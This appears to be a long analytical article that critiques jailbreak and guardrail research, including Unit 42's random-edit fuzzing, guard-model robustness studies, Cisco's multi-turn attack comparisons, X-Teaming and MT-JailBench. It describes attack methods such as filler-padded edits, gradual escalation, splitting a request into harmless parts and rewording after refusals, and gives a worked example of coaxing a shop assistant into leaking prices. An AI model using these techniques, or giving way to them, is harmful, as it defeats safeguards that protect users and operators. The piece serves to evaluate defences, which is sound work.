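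Researchers were already using genetic algorithms to jailbreak language models in 2023, and a more recent attack uses one to make a safety check reason for longer.

### How much selection Unit 42's method involves

Unit 42 calls its method "genetic algorithm-inspired". The program starts with the main words of a disallowed question and a stock of harmless filler, then applies small, randomly chosen edits one after another. It sends the text to a model only after the last edit, so the model's replies can't influence the edits.

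The program then calculates a score from the reply, but the article doesn't explain what the score is for. None of the published steps drops weak variants or combines two strong ones. Unit 42 adds that a tester can repeat the whole process until something works, but repeating it doesn't select stronger variants. The program may do more than this, since the article merges several steps to simplify the explanation. As published, the method is much closer to random fuzzing than to a genetic algorithm.

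The experiment's design also suggests this. Unit 42 sent the same variants to all four models. If the program had bred them to defeat one model, the results for the other three would measure how well an attack transfers between models, and the article doesn't present them that way.

Techzine's *AI chatbots can still tell you how to make a bomb* gives a different account, in which each generation of prompts inherits the traits of the most effective ones and the researchers needed only 100 generations to break several popular models. Unit 42 reports that 100 iterations were enough to find some evasions and that it made 100 variants of each question, but it doesn't describe 100 rounds of selection.

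If the edits were random, the result of 16 out of 100 is a fair estimate of how often a single random variant works, but it is weak evidence of what a real genetic algorithm could do. An attacker who kept the variants that came closest and built on them would probably do better.

### The 400 variants

Unit 42 used four seed questions, each about how to build a different type of explosive weapon, and generated 100 variants of each. It tested one closed model, two open models, and an open content filter that gives a yes-or-no verdict on a prompt. It doesn't name them, but says they came out in 2024 and 2025 and were among the most popular and advanced for building applications.

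An attack succeeded if one of the three answering models gave information about the explosive's ingredients, or if the filter labelled the variant benign. The table gives the number of successes per 100 variants.

| Model | Bomb | Napalm | Ordnance | Torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 5 | 16 | 8 | 90 |
| Open model 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Open model 2 | 20 | 63 | 24 | 75 |
| Open content filter | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 |

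The closed model did better than one open model and worse than the other, so Unit 42 is right that these results don't show that closed models are safer. Unit 42 also points out that a tester who tried only the bomb question would have badly misjudged the closed model.

The closed model's 90 for torpedoes is the oddest result among the answering models. Unit 42 treats it as a weak spot tied to one keyword, but it may also be that the developer never meant the model to refuse. Encyclopedias describe torpedoes at length, and a general description of a torpedo's components would count as a success under Unit 42's definition. The one successful answer that Unit 42 prints, about ordnance, begins as a list of main components.

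Sending the original torpedo question would help settle this. If the closed model answers it, the 90 has nothing to do with evasion. Unit 42 expects models to refuse such questions when asked directly, but reports no results for the unedited versions.

At the other end of the table, open model 1 answered one of 100 bomb variants, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 5.4%. Under the simple formula for repeated attempts, an attacker would need about 390 variants for an even chance of success at the lower rate, but only about 13 at the higher one. The experiment therefore leaves the number of attempts uncertain by a factor of about 30, although Unit 42 is correct in principle that an attacker who automates the attempts can succeed reliably even when the guardrail's failure rate is low.

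The differences between open model 1's four results are also small enough to be chance. Combined, they come to nine successes in 400, or 2.25%, with an interval of roughly 1.2% to 4.2%. The closed model's jump from 5 to 90 is too large to be chance. However, these intervals account only for randomness in the edits. All four questions were about explosives, so the intervals don't measure how the same models would handle fraud, malware or a shop's secret prices.

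Unit 42 thinks the shop's problem of catching requests outside its product's purpose may be harder than catching harmful ones. Such requests may look entirely innocent, whereas a request to build a weapon usually contains a word that helps a filter detect it. There is no reason for a general harmful-content filter to block a question about the price of a kettle, however the customer words it.

Unit 42 also ran the test in 2024, on a release of the same model family about four versions older, and saw comparable rates. It suggests that the models' resistance to this kind of attack may not have improved as fast as their other abilities, but acknowledges that the comparison wasn't controlled. It doesn't publish the 2024 figures, and neither test covers the leading models of late 2026. The article ends by recommending a product that screens prompts and answers, sold by Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto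 Networks.

### What a benign label means

Unit 42 says the variants preserve the meaning of the original question. But random edits can damage a question, and the article doesn't report any check of whether the variants kept their meaning.

Garbling a request lowers the attack's success rate against answering models and can raise it against a filter. If an answering model lists the ingredients of an explosive, enough of the request must have survived for the model to recognise the subject. A variant too garbled to understand will usually get a confused reply, which counts as a failed attack. But if the edits jumbled the kettle question so badly that it no longer asked for a price, a filter would be right to label it benign, and Unit 42 would still count that as an evasion.

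Other research suggests that repeated rewording can damage a prompt considerably. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) rewords ordinary questions so that models make factual mistakes. Further rounds of rewording moved the questions away from their original meaning, lowered the quality of the answers and made the attack easier to detect. All of the paper's reworded questions passed a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. Unit 42's randomly edited variants probably look much stranger than those fluent questions, so the same filter might catch some of them.

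Unit 42's table gives a minimum for how often the filter was wrong. Open model 2 gave harmful answers to 63 of the napalm variants, and the filter flagged only one napalm variant, so at least 62 got past the filter and were clear enough to draw a harmful answer. The same calculation, using whichever model answered most often, gives minimums of 18 for bombs, 21 for ordnance and 88 for torpedoes. The data therefore establish that the filter missed usable attacks at a rate of at least 18% to 88%, depending on the subject, rather than 97% to 99%.

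The harmless filler may have contributed to these misses. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested filters on text that included retrieved documents, as happens when an assistant looks something up before it answers. Harmless Wikipedia passages made the filters more likely to judge text safe, which reduced false positives but also caused them to miss unsafe questions. Unit 42's filter may have had the same bias, although scattered filler differs from retrieved documents.

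Rewording may also have had little to do with the result. A filter that labels everything benign would score 100 on this test, and so would one trained to detect a different kind of harm. To rule this out, Unit 42 would have had to report the filter's verdicts on the four original questions. It would also have had to send harmless questions with the same random edits, because a filter that catches scrambled attacks by blocking all scrambled text would also block a shop's customers when they make typos.

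### A filter and a model together

Unit 42 tested the filter on its own, not as an additional layer alongside a model, even though it asks why an additional safety layer appears less robust than the models themselves. In a product that combines the two, an attack has to both pass the filter and get a harmful answer from the model.

The published counts are enough to work out roughly how often that would happen. If the filter passes *f* variants out of *n*, and the model answers *a* of the same *n*, the number that get through both lies between

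max(0, *f* + *a* − *n*) and min(*f*, *a*)

The upper limit holds because a variant gets through both only if the filter passes it and the model answers it. The lower limit is the defender's best case, in which the model would have answered every variant the filter blocks. For the closed model and torpedoes, the filter passes 98 variants and the model answers 90. The filter blocks two variants, which may or may not be among those 90, so between 88 and 90 get through both.

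| Variants out of 100 that pass the filter and get a harmful answer | Bomb | Napalm | Ordnance | Torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 3–5 | 15–16 | 5–8 | 88–90 |
| Open model 1 | 0–1 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 0–2 |
| Open model 2 | 18–20 | 62–63 | 21–24 | 73–75 |

The filter could have stopped at most three attacks in any of the 12 combinations, so it would have added very little protection. But a product that put this filter in front of open model 1 would have failed on at most four variants in 100 for any subject, even though the filter alone passed 98%. The product fails as often as the filter only if the model behind it refuses nothing. Unit 42 warns about a similar case, in which a company treats the filter as its main control and leaves everything else permissive.

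These ranges are narrow only because the filter blocked so little. If a filter passed 50 variants out of 100 and the model answered 50, the combined number could be anything from 0 to 50. Multiplying the two rates gives 25, which assumes the layers fail independently. If the same wording gets past both, the true number will be higher. A developer with a reasonably good filter therefore has to test the layers together.

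*GuardrailAgent* (2026) tests automated rephrasing against a three-stage system. The first stage compares each message with a store of known jailbreaks, and the second, InputAgent, inspects the messages that pass. Messages that pass both go to ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword 1,440 jailbreak prompts step by step, stopping when a prompt no longer resembled anything in the store. Of these, 232 got past the store, 48 also got past InputAgent, and 20 produced a harmful answer.

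That is a success rate of 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for the same prompts in their original wording. Rewording helped the attack past the first stage but made it less successful overall. The researchers suggest that the rewording may have removed whatever made the jailbreaks work. This fits the results for prompts that got past InputAgent, where about seven in ten of the originals succeeded against the model, compared with about four in ten of the reworded ones.

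The rewording used feedback from the first stage alone, so it favored prompts that looked unfamiliar even if they no longer worked. An attacker who scored each version by the model's final answer would have discarded those prompts and might have done more damage.

### Filters that resist altered text

In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the comparisons missing from Unit 42's study. They tested 15 open models as content filters. Thirteen were guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The other two were the same general-purpose model with different instructions.

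Each model classified 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, then altered versions of them. The alterations included misspelled keywords, disguised spellings, codes and, for the unsafe prompts, veiled language such as euphemisms. Bassani and Sanchez wrote the veiled versions by hand because they found that automatic methods often changed the meaning. Unit 42's random edits may also have changed the meaning of its prompts.

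The table shows results for four of the guard models. A misspelled unsafe prompt counts as a miss if any of five kinds of misspelling got it past the filter.

| Guard model | Unsafe missed, original | Unsafe missed, misspelled | Unsafe missed, veiled | Safe blocked, original | Safe blocked, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 0% | 0–2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
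| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 7% | 1% | 7–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 40–62% |

Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for more than half of all guard model downloads from the main public repository in early 2025. It caught 99 of the 100 original unsafe prompts but missed about a third of the veiled ones. Across all 15 models, the average miss rate rose from about 7% to about 30% with veiled language. The filters clearly rely partly on wording. These results are better evidence of that than Unit 42's 98%, because the miss rates for the original prompts are known and a person wrote the alternatives.

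IBM's Granite Guardian models appear much more robust on unsafe prompts, but they also block many safe ones. The smallest model blocked every misspelled unsafe prompt, along with 40% to 62% of the misspelled safe ones, depending on the kind of mistake. With one disguised spelling, each of the four Granite models blocked at least 92 of the 100 safe prompts. They seem to have learned to treat strange text as dangerous regardless of its content. With one of the codes, the smaller of the two Granite models in the table blocked every prompt, safe or unsafe, while the larger one passed every prompt. Neither could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, but a test with only unsafe prompts would have given the smaller model a perfect score and the larger one a zero.

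The Granite models missed 3% to 9% of the harmful prompts written in veiled language. This may reflect better training, as Bassani and Sanchez suggest. But there were no veiled versions of the safe prompts, so it isn't clear whether the models would also have blocked innocent euphemisms.

Some of the apparent robustness came from familiarity with particular attacks. Bassani and Sanchez tested a published jailbreak that hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, and the Granite models caught almost all of these prompts. The researchers then reworded the jailbreak but kept its logic. The smallest Granite model had missed none of the original versions, but it missed 98 of the 100 unsafe requests after the rewording when the attacker could choose the best of five scenes. The larger model in the table went from 0 misses to 29. The filters had probably been trained on this jailbreak or something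 similar, and had learned its wording better than its logic.

The study also indicates how much a search guided by scores can improve on random alteration. No single kind of misspelling got more than 13% of the unsafe prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B. Adding the most effective token (a word or piece of a word) found by a search that used the model's weights got 54% past. This search averaged 44.5% across the 15 models. Attackers can run it on any filter they can download, but not on a closed commercial one.

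With 100 prompts, each of these figures could easily be off by several percentage points. The prompts were all in English, the models were small, and getting past a filter doesn't mean that the model behind it would have answered. Bassani and Sanchez left out commercial services, but altered characters and automated searches for evasive wording can also get attacks past detectors such as Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard.

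The jailbreak prompts in Unit 42's earlier test of commercial platforms all came from a public test set, so the platforms' developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones to see how much this might matter. The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

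Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the training data, but the two sets also differed in difficulty. The public set included hundreds of harmless prompts, many of them ordinary conversations. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, and many of those used professional settings such as research or business as cover. With only 145 prompts, the new set has a margin of error of about eight points, far too small to explain the drop. The experiment shows that a good score on public prompts doesn't carry over to unfamiliar attacks, but it can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of harder prompts. A Granite model had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points, but it was also one of two models that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict.

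Young's results also disagree with Bassani and Sanchez's. In Young's test, the Llama Guard models detected between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful prompts. Bassani and Sanchez found that Llama Guard 3 8B detected 90% on average, even when they wrapped the prompts in jailbreaks from online forums. The two studies used different prompts, but both included jailbreaks collected from the internet, so differences in how they ran the models or read the models' verdicts may partly explain the gap. Anyone choosing a filter would have to test it on their own traffic.

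### Retraining on reworded text

The obvious remedy is to train a filter on many wordings of the same message. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tried this with six open guard models used as output filters. One of the guards gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41, below the threshold for safe.

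Their method needs no human labels. A language model writes several paraphrases of an answer, and the guard scores each of them. The researchers calculate one target score for the whole set, then train the guard to reduce the average distance between its scores and the target:

loss = (1/*n*) × Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|

Here *p*ᵢ is the guard's score for paraphrase *i*, *p̂* is the target, and *n* is the number of paraphrases.

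When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the training target, the guards became very consistent but less accurate. The training pushed their scores towards "safe", and a guard that calls everything safe is always consistent. They instead set the target according to how the scores are spread. If most paraphrases score low and a few score much higher, they set it near the low group, so that the few high scores can't make the whole set look safe.

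They measured success by label flips, counting an answer as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got the opposite verdict. The six guards' average flip rates ranged from 28% to 51% before retraining and from 7% to 25% afterwards. Accuracy on a separate test set rose by one to just over three percentage points for five guards and was almost unchanged for the sixth.

The averages overstate how often the guards changed their verdicts, because Pinneri and Louizos gave equal weight to original answers that a guard scored as confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe. Before retraining, the larger Llama Guard averaged about 45%, but this isn't the share of all answers on which its verdict changed. Its verdict changed on 50% of the confidently unsafe answers, 83% of the ambiguous ones and only 0.25% of the confidently safe ones.

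Some of the flips may also have been correct, because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the meaning. The paper treats an instruction not to let anyone in as equivalent to one to prevent unauthorised access. A guard originally scored the first 0.21 and the second 0.90, and a human might well see a difference too.

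The improvement partly carried over to styles that the guards had not seen in training, including legal language and pirate talk. Flips from confidently unsafe to safe, which attackers want, became less common for all six guards. They fell from 58% to 37% for the larger Llama Guard and from 85% to 27% for the smaller one. But flips from confidently safe to unsafe became more common for three of the six. For the larger Granite model, they rose from 19% to 27%, so in a shop it would block more harmless answers because of their style.

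Pinneri and Louizos note that they tested natural variation in wording, not attacks. An attacker who can send hundreds of variants needs only one that the filter misclassifies. Even after retraining, when answers that the larger Llama Guard had confidently classified as unsafe appeared in an unfamiliar style, it changed its verdict on more than a third of them.

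## Multi-turn attacks: refusals that give way over a conversation

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker holds a conversation with the model and adapts each message to the last answer. Unit 42's program never adapted its variants to a model's replies. The network equipment company Cisco has run two large comparisons of such conversations with single messages. In the first, conversations succeeded 64% of the time on average and single messages 13%. In the second, the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% with single messages to 73% with conversations, but three Amazon models resisted conversations better than single messages.

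Cisco concludes that a model's score on single messages does little to predict how well it will resist attack over a conversation, and its figures support that. The figures don't show why multi-turn attacks work, which matters for defence. A limit on attempts helps against someone who keeps trying, but it does little against someone who needs only a few harmless-looking questions.

### Three explanations

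A language model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own replies, so earlier turns can change how it interprets the next request. Suppose the customer tells the shop's assistant that she is checking labels for spelling mistakes, and asks it to read out last month's kettle label, then this week's, then Monday's. The assistant might refuse the request for Monday's label on its own, but after two harmless labels the request looks like the next step in a job the assistant has already agreed to do.

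*Pigeonholing* (2026) shows that earlier turns can mislead a model even when nobody is attacking it. The researchers tested models in conversations that already contained mistakes. In one set of results, the average of six test scores fell from 48.1 after one mistake to 37.8 after five. One score hardly moved, and another fell from 23.3 to 10.2. These scores measure accuracy rather than safety, but they show how strongly a model's earlier replies can affect its later ones.

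The customer can also split her task into parts that each look harmless. She asks what the kettle costs today, which anyone can see on the website, and learns it is £40. She asks what colour its label will be next week, and the assistant says yellow. Later she asks what yellow labels mean, and it says 25% off. She now knows that the kettle will cost £30 on Monday. The assistant never refused, because no single question seemed to warrant it, and an output filter scanning for next week's prices would have found none.

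Or the customer may succeed because she gets more tries. She asks for Monday's price, is refused, and rewords her request until the assistant complies. The conversation doesn't help her, because she could do just as well by opening a new chat for each attempt. She may learn from each refusal what to avoid next time, but she can use that lesson in a new chat too.

Most real attacks probably mix all of these. Two experiments would help separate them. Researchers could send the model only the last message of a successful conversation, to see whether the earlier turns were necessary. They could also give the attacker the same number of messages but start a new chat for each one. Neither of Cisco's studies ran either experiment.

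### Eight open-weight models

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts drawn at random from a private database. For the conversations, they chose 96 harmful goals and had another language model pursue them using five strategies: gradual escalation, splitting a request into parts, role-play, ambiguity about the subject, and reframing a request after a refusal. Conversations averaged five to ten turns.

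| Model | ASR, single message | ASR, conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

Chang and colleagues describe this as a two- to tenfold increase, although their figures range from 1.7 to 8.5. VentureBeat made the gap look larger still when it reported in a headline that models block 87% of single attacks but just 8% when attackers persist. The 87% is the average for all eight models, while the 8% seems to be the result for Mistral Large-2 alone. On average, the models withstood about 36% of the conversations.

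Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, both to carry out the attacks and to judge whether they succeeded. They say this made the assessment objective, but they don't compare the model's judgments with human labels, and they warn that the results may include false positives and false negatives. They also don't explain whether the model graded each reply or only the conversation as a whole. Grading each reply would give it more chances to wrongly count an attack as successful in a conversation than on a single message.

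It is also unclear what the rates are percentages of. Chang and colleagues say they measured success by conversation, and they report 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 per model. But they give Mistral Large-2 a rate of 94.78% for just one of the five strategies, which requires at least 115 trials. Either the rates are based on something smaller than a conversation, or there were many more conversations than the paper reports. Readers therefore can't calculate a margin of error for the conversation rates.

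The five strategies worked about equally well, with success rates between 62% and 66% when averaged over the eight models. These similar rates don't help to separate the three explanations, even though the strategies work differently. Gradual escalation depends on earlier turns, splitting depends on harmless parts, and reframing a refused request is mostly another try. Either these mechanisms happen to be equally effective, or most of the success comes from something the strategies share, such as the number of turns or the chance to react to replies.

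Chang and colleagues attribute the low success rate of multi-turn attacks on Gemma to Google's emphasis on safety, and the high rates for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to developers who put capability first. They infer this from the developers' published documents and did not test it. Gemma 3 1B is also by far the smallest of the eight models. Single-message attacks succeeded against it more often than against the average model, which is hard to explain by better safety training. It may have been too weak to follow a long conversation to its harmful end.

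### Fifteen closed models

In May 2026, Cisco published a similar comparison of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It used 30,090 single prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time and multi-turn attacks 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | ASR, single message | ASR, multi-turn | Change in points |
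|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

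Single-message attacks succeeded less often against Gemini 3 Pro than against Nova 2 Lite, but multi-turn attacks succeeded about nine times as often against Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had very low single-message rates that were almost the same, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was more than twice Claude's.

The results for Amazon's Nova models are hard to reconcile with any of the three explanations. A competent attacker should never do worse in a conversation than with a single message, because he can open with his best single message and continue only if it fails. If the Nova models really were safer in conversation, Cisco's single prompts must have been better attacks on them than its conversations.

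The two sets of attacks seem to have differed a good deal. Many of the single prompts used known jailbreak techniques, such as impersonation and soft paraphrase, and Cisco chose its prompts partly because they had worked well before. A model especially vulnerable to those techniques would do badly on single prompts and better against an attacker who talks to it in ordinary language. A different mix of subjects could also have changed the overall rates considerably, because the multi-turn success rate across all 15 models ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder.

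If the sets of requests differ enough to lower a rate by 35 points, that difference could also account for part of an increase. These figures therefore don't show how much of Gemini's 55-point rise comes from the conversation rather than from the change in requests.

The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast avoids this problem, because Cisco ran the same test on both. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate by 44.83 points, roughly halving it, but cut the single-message rate by only about ten. Reasoning may help a model detect where a conversation is heading, although Cisco didn't test that explanation or compare any other model with and without reasoning.

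Larger models were not consistently safer. The full GPT-5.4 had a multi-turn rate of 24.68%, compared with 12.18% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 12.61% for GPT-5.4 Nano. As with Gemma 3 1B, the smaller models may have been less able to keep up a long conversation or to produce an answer that counted as harmful.

The choice of strategy again made less difference than the choice of model. Success rates averaged over the 15 models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, but within every strategy the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 points. Role-play was the least successful of the five strategies on average in the 2025 study, so the ranking of strategies doesn't seem stable.

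With about 466 attacks per model, Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn rate has a conventional margin of error of about three points. The true margin is probably wider, because Cisco grouped the attacks into 1,456 conversations of about five attacks each, and attacks in the same group are unlikely to be independent. The difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be chance, but the five Anthropic models, at 11% to 16%, are too close to rank with much confidence.

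Cisco tested the models without system prompts (the standing instructions that would contain the shop's house rule) and without added content filters, so its rates measure refusal alone. Cisco sells AI security products, used one of them to run the 2025 study, and recommended in that study that companies buy guardrails from third parties. This commercial interest is a reason for an independent group to repeat the tests with matched requests, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

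### How much do extra tries explain?

The title of a 2025 paper, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, states the sceptical view. The formula for repeated attempts gives a rough estimate of how much extra tries alone could raise the success rate. The next table assumes that each multi-turn attack gave the attacker five independent tries, each succeeding at the model's single-message rate. The last column shows how many such tries would produce the multi-turn rate Cisco measured.

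| Model | ASR, single message | Expected after five tries | Measured, multi-turn | Tries needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 63% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 13% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 10.5% | 11.16% | 5.3 |

Five tries would account for nearly all of Claude's multi-turn rate, most of Gemini's and about half of GPT-5.4's. Ten tries would produce a ninefold increase like GPT-5.4's, so an increase of that size doesn't by itself show that the guardrail collapses in conversation.

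Five turns is only an assumption, because Cisco doesn't report how many turns its 2026 attacks took. The attacks in the 2025 study took five to ten turns on average. If every turn were an independent try, the eight open models in that study would have an average success rate of about 48% after five turns and 71% after ten, compared with the 64% that Chang and colleagues measured.

The formula is less accurate for individual models. It predicted that Phi-4 would give way in 28% to 48% of conversations, but the measured rate was 54%. For Qwen3-32B, it predicted 49% to 74%, and the measured rate was 86%. Mistral Large-2 and Llama 3.3 also exceeded the ten-turn estimate, though by less. Gemma 3 1B gave way in only 26% of conversations, compared with a predicted 56% to 81%. Extra tries could explain the average while other factors cause the differences between models.

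The formula probably overstates the effect of extra tries. Models refuse some requests almost every time, so repeated attempts at them achieve little. Many turns also aren't real attempts, since an attacker who escalates gradually starts with harmless subjects. The conversation itself therefore probably accounts for more of the attacks' success than the formula implies. But the calculation also assumes that the single prompts and the multi-turn attacks are equally difficult, and the Nova results show that this can be badly wrong.

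Varying the number of tries while keeping the requests the same would give better evidence. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this with an automated attack. One model writes plans for a conversation, each with an invented person, a reason for asking and a route from a neutral subject to the harmful goal. A second model carries out the plans, and a third scores each reply from 1 to 5. When the score falls, the system rewrites the message and tries again. The attack succeeds if any reply under any plan scores 5.

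On the HarmBench test set, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of requests against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3. It reached 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only when allowed more plans, turns and rewrites. All of these models are now old. GPT-4o wrote the plans and scored the replies, so in the test against GPT-4o it was scoring its own replies. Its verdicts matched those of HarmBench's own classifier 84.5% of the time.

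To see what drove these results, Rahman and colleagues varied the number of turns and the number of plans separately, with the rewriting switched off. Their target was a small Llama model already trained against multi-turn attacks. With 10 plans per request, the success rate rose from 19.5% with a limit of two turns to 92.7% with a limit of eight. With seven turns, it rose from 70.7% with 10 plans to 97.6% with 40.

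These percentages are all consistent with a set of only 41 requests. If that is the size, successful attacks rose from 8 to 38 with more turns and from 29 to 40 with more plans. At ten turns, the success rate fell to 87.8%. Rahman and colleagues suggest that long conversations may dilute the context, but the drop would be only two requests out of 41.

Each new plan starts a new conversation, so the gain from 40 plans comes entirely from extra, varied tries. The gain from extra turns is harder to interpret because each turn both adds a try and lengthens the conversation history. A plan that begins with a neutral subject may also barely reach its goal in two turns, which would make the starting rate artificially low.

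*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled comparison. It tested five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests, first with the settings from each attack's original paper and up to 50 messages to the model, then with a limit of ten messages and no starting over. Finally, it counted a success under the ten-message limit only if three different judges agreed. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

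| Attack | ASR, up to 50 messages | ASR, up to 10 messages | ASR, up to 10 messages, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The two attacks that look most dangerous in the first column are among the three weakest in the last column. Chain of Attack lost much of its lead when limited to fewer messages, and most of what remained under stricter judging. Foot-In-The-Door worked almost as well with fewer messages, but its original judge was extremely lenient.

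The attacks that can restart with a new plan or repeatedly backtrack depended heavily on extra tries. X-Teaming's success rate fell by 16 to 31 points under the ten-message limit, depending on the model. Crescendo, which escalates gradually from a harmless subject, changed by no more than about five points on any of the four models. Even with the ten-message limit and three judges, it succeeded on 67.3% of requests against GPT-4o.

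Crescendo's results suggest that an attacker doesn't need a huge number of tries, but they don't show that the attacks succeeded because of the conversation. Ten messages give an attacker ten chances, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the attacks with ten separate single messages. Against GPT-4o, ten independent messages, each with a 10.6% chance of success, would also have a 67.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

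Their other experiments suggest that adaptation is important. When they replaced the parts of Crescendo one at a time, replacing the part that writes the next message made the most difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under the controlled conditions, both base each message on the model's replies, while the other three use messages planned in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the advantage. But an attacker can use the replies to build on the conversation or to learn what the model refuses, and only building on the conversation requires staying in the same chat.

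They also combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's way of rewriting them and deciding when to restart. The combination outperformed both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. Extra tries and a good conversation therefore seem to work best together, which would make it hard to credit either with a fixed share of the success.

Different teams can get quite different results from the same attack. Rahman and colleagues report a 46% success rate for Crescendo against GPT-4o, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 74.2% with its original settings. That gap is larger than many of the differences researchers report between methods. Comparisons with older results can also be misleading. *M2S* (2025) reports that human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests in multi-turn conversations, against defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-message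 attacks below 10%. The human attacks differed in both who carried them out and how many messages they used, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the conversation.

### Training models on attack conversations

If models refuse well in single messages because they were trained mostly on single messages, developers could train them on conversations too. Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to build XGuard-Train, a dataset for this purpose. They generated 30,000 attack conversations from 10,000 harmful requests and replaced the model's harmful replies with refusals. The shop could similarly collect conversations in which a customer talked the assistant into giving a price, replace the reply that gave the price with a refusal, and train the assistant on the edited conversations.

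The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on about 14,000 of the conversations mixed with general training data. For comparison, they trained some versions on the general data alone and others on SafeMTData, an older multi-turn safety dataset. They then attacked each version with X-Teaming and with ActorAttack, the method behind SafeMTData.

| Model and training data | ASR, X-Teaming | ASR, ActorAttack |
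|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general data only | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general data only | 80.5% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% |

Each dataset gave the best protection against the attack that produced it. SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success rate against Qwen by more than half but made almost no difference to X-Teaming's. XGuard-Train roughly halved X-Teaming's rate but lowered ActorAttack's by only three points. Rahman and colleagues suspect that SafeMTData overfits to ActorAttack, and the same criticism seems to apply to their own dataset, XGuard-Train, at least for Qwen. Bassani and Sanchez found a similar weakness in content filters, which caught a familiar jailbreak but missed reworded versions of it.

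The two Llama figures for X-Teaming after safety training come from the paper's text. The paper's table gives 93.7% for SafeMTData and 52.2% for XGuard-Train, with a note that those tests used a larger attack budget. The lower figures in the text presumably come from the normal budget. If so, extra plans, turns and rewrites more than doubled the success rate against the best-trained model. Training made each conversation less likely to succeed, but an attacker with more time could regain much of the earlier success rate.

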